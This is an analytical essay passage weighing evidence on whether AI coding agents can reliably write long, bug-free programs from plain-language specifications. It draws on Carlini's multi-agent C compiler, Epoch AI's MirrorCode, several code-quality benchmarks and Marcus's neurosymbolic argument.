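Suppose a user wants a program that takes bookings for a guest house. The agent reads the request and any existing files, writes code, and runs it against a test suite, a set of automatic checks that the output is right for chosen inputs. One check might fail because a stay ending on 29 February crashes the program. The harness passes the error message to the model, which looks for the cause, edits the code and runs the checks again. This continues until every check passes or the budget runs out.

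The loop largely avoids the exponential growth that Davis predicted for AlphaCode. But it removes only the bugs that a check exposes. If nobody tests whether two guests can book the same room at the same moment, the agent gets no error and the bug stays in the code. A repair can also break something else.

A rough calculation shows how good the checks must be. Suppose an agent's first draft has 17 bugs per 1,000 lines, as the seL4 kernel had before its proof, and the checks expose 99% of them. A 10,000-line program would still have 1.7 bugs on average and less than a one-in-five chance of having none. To raise that chance to 90%, the checks would have to expose about 99.94% of the bugs.

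Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates the change in programmers' habits to November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. He considers the model especially important in combination with Anthropic's Claude Code harness. He quotes Adam Tornhill, who had programmed for almost four decades, stopped writing code by hand at about that time, and has directed agents since.

### Anthropic's C compiler

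Three months later, agents produced a program ten times as long as Marcus's criterion requires. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes how he had 16 copies of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Each agent worked in an endless loop. It claimed a task by writing a small file to keep the others from taking it, did the work, merged its changes with theirs and started again.

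After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler in Rust for just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line. They generated 140 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models produce), or about 1,400 per line of the finished compiler. Most of that output presumably went into reasoning, testing and code that the agents later replaced.

The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, as well as the databases SQLite and Postgres and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library, so the program satisfies the library clause unless code recalled from training counts as library code.

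The compiler clearly fails the strict reading of "bug-free". Some tests fail, some projects do not compile, and Carlini calls its assembler and linker, which handle the last stages of building a program, "still somewhat buggy". For the demonstration video, he used the assembler and linker of GCC, a long-established free compiler. On x86 processors, one part of starting Linux also requires code that fits within 32 kilobytes. Claude's version took more than 60, so the compiler calls GCC for that part. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

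The human-standard reading is harder to apply. Carlini says the project cost a fraction of what he would have needed to do it himself, and few programmers could write such a compiler in two weeks. But a professional team on an ordinary schedule would probably not deliver one with a buggy assembler. Carlini also says the code is nowhere near the quality an expert Rust programmer might achieve, although untidy code can still be correct.

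The criterion also requires a system to succeed "reliably", and one compiler is at most one success. Carlini had tested earlier Claude 4 models on the same project. Most could barely produce a functional compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

The specification was fairly short and in ordinary language, but an expert wrote it and made some of the design decisions. Carlini also put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback the agents received. He found good test suites, wrote scripts that built real programs, and added tests whenever he noticed a new kind of mistake. When the agents began breaking old features, he added automatic checks on every change. He kept the test output short because long logs leave less room for useful information in the limited text a model can work with at one time.

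Carlini's most important contribution was probably a way of locating faults in the Linux build. At first all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. He then used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler to compile the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and further rounds narrowed it down. This let different agents fix different bugs. A non-expert could not have devised this method, and most new programs have no finished equivalent to compare against.

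Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). One point Willison took from the review, which fits Carlini's account well, was that AI coding automates implementation and so makes design and stewardship more important.

### MirrorCode

In each MirrorCode task, Epoch AI gives an agent a finished program that it can run for comparison but whose source code it cannot see, along with documentation and example test inputs. The agent has to write its own version without internet access or third-party libraries. That version passes only if its output exactly matches the original's on every test, including hidden tests, which make up 34% of the total on average.

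The best-known result is a reimplementation of gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to reimplement it. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. Even the best reimplementations failed one of the 2,001 tests, an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates, so Epoch AI calls them near-perfect rather than complete.

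One known bug in a program of that size would be excellent by human standards, but there may be others. If 680 of the tests were hidden and a program passed them all, an evaluator could be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about one in 230 similar inputs. That failure rate would be impressive for a working tool, but it is far from proof that the program has no bugs.

Clark reports in *Import AI 466* that AI achieved at least one perfect run on 17 of the 25 programs in the benchmark. Another four had a run above 99%, and the remaining four did not. AI struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code. The successes include pkl, a configuration language whose original has 61,000 lines of code.

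These line counts are for the original programs, not the AI's versions. Another target, qsv_select, comes from a codebase of 87,000 lines but only selects and reorders columns in a table, which probably takes far fewer. Gotree has many commands, so it is better evidence that AI can write programs as long as the criterion requires.

A perfect run on 17 programs also does not show reliability, because it is the best of several attempts by several models. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 had the highest score when the benchmark was released, at 56%. An AI that succeeded 56% of the time would have about a one-in-20-million chance of writing 29 correct programs in a row.

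Newer models have done well on a similar task without mastering it. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tests whether models can reimplement working programs in another language. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best score at the end of October, 69.83%. The two benchmarks use different programs and scoring, so the difference between this score and 56% does not measure progress.

Models were probably trained on many of the open-source programs in MirrorCode, so some of their success may come from memorisation. Epoch AI doubts that this explains most of it. The models reimplemented several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others that they seemed to have memorised.

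Reimplementation arguably counts as building from a natural-language specification, since the documentation is in natural language and a customer might reasonably ask for a copy of an existing program. But the agent can also run the original on any input to see the correct output. A customer who wants something new has no such program and often has not decided what should happen in unusual cases. MirrorCode is stricter in another respect, because a customer would accept many slightly different outputs. On balance, it is good evidence that AI can implement a long, settled design, but it does not test whether AI can turn a customer's wishes into such a design.

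### Working code with bugs

Three benchmarks from autumn 2026 help to show which defects remain in agents' code. Snorkel AI publishes results for SlopCodeBench, which tracks the quality of a codebase as an agent extends it through a series of checkpoints, 196 in all across 36 problems. Endor Labs, a security company, grades code separately on whether it works and whether it is secure. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) applies criteria based on what the maintainers of open-source projects would accept. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears in all three:

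| Benchmark | Measure | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Endor Labs | Code works | 82.1% |
| Endor Labs | Code is secure | 34.1% |
| SlopCodeBench | Checkpoints solved, core measure | 69.4% |
| SlopCodeBench | Checkpoints solved, strict measure | 16.3% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Weighted score on maintainers' criteria | 42.8% |

Comparing results within a benchmark is more informative than comparing them across benchmarks, because different benchmarks set different tasks. In the Endor Labs test, at least 58% of the solutions that worked were insecure. GPT-6 Astra failed the strict measure on more than three quarters of the SlopCodeBench checkpoints it solved on the core measure. Endor Labs sells security tools and may well have chosen tasks where security is difficult, but a security hole is still a bug even if the customer never notices it.

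Orlanski, one of SlopCodeBench's developers, describes how code by two earlier models deteriorated. Opus 4.6 copied and pasted code, GPT-5.3 Codex added too many layers of abstraction, and both wrote "god functions", which do far too much. Such code may run correctly at first but is harder to change safely, which matters if a customer keeps revising the requirements.

FrontierCode also suggests that larger changes remain harder. The reference solutions in version 2.0 modify 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and the best score, by Opus 5.5, fell from 54.6% to 45.5%. Stricter grading probably accounts for part of the fall. All these results predate Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November.

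### Requests from non-experts

The user in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) is closer to Marcus's non-expert. Mollick is a professor of entrepreneurship who makes requests in ordinary language. He asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. Fable examined the keyboard's two control apps to learn how the lights and joystick work, then wrote six games that ran on the first try.

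A website recreating a notoriously hard 1941 literature course took more discussion. Mollick found the first version accurate but joyless and the second childish. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of his complaint but had detected none of them on its own. Mollick checked the site, partly with other AI systems, and found no major errors.

This is encouraging evidence about how well agents work with a non-expert, although Mollick writes about AI regularly and is better at instructing it than most people. He also does not give the programs' lengths. More importantly, a user can easily see that a website is dull but not that it mishandles a rare input. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports that models still struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints, so people have to step in.

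### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification would give an agent a much better check than the tests Carlini and Epoch AI relied on, because the agent could repair its program and its proof until a proof checker accepted them. A 10,000-line program with a complete proof would be far stronger evidence under the strict reading of the criterion. At the seL4 team's ratio of about 23 lines of proof per line of C, the proof would be about 230,000 lines long.

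AI can already produce difficult machine-checked proofs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

But a proof of a theorem differs from the kind of program Marcus described. It establishes one short statement that mathematicians had agreed on long before anyone could prove it, and they can check that the formal version matches it. The proof doesn't have to handle unexpected inputs or be convenient to use. A booking program may have hundreds of requirements, many of which the guest-house owner has never stated, so a formal specification could easily omit half of them.

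### Marcus on Claude Code

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, written after the source code of Claude Code leaked, Marcus called the coding agent the most important development since the large language model. He pointed to a 3,167-line file at its centre, which consists largely of if-then rules with 486 branch points. In his view, this makes Claude Code an example of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, programs or logic. He attributed its success to that combination and not to scaling, which means training ever larger models on more data.

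Marcus also wrote that Claude Code "ain't perfect, or even close" and that its symbolic code is a mess. He argued that trustworthy AI still needs advances in knowledge, reasoning and models of the world.

The criterion concerns what "AI" can do, so a language model used with a harness could meet it. If one did so by 2029, Marcus's 2022 forecast would be wrong, even if he were right to credit the harness.

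A critic could also accuse Marcus of shifting his claim, since he spent much of the 2022 letter on the weaknesses of deep learning and now treats a product built around a language model as vindication. Marcus answers that he has argued for neurosymbolic AI for 25 years, including in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* and in a 2019 debate with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. That is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it does not show that the product's symbolic part explains the recent progress.

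There is also considerable evidence that better models matter. Carlini ran his agents in a short shell loop around Claude Code and found that successive models got much further with the same compiler project. Epoch AI uses a simple harness for every model in MirrorCode, yet the benchmark's developers estimate, in a passage Clark quotes, that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored only about 30%. Marcus can reply that even a simple harness lets the model run code, which he counts as symbolic AI. But by that definition almost any coding agent is neurosymbolic, so the label cannot explain why some are much better than others.
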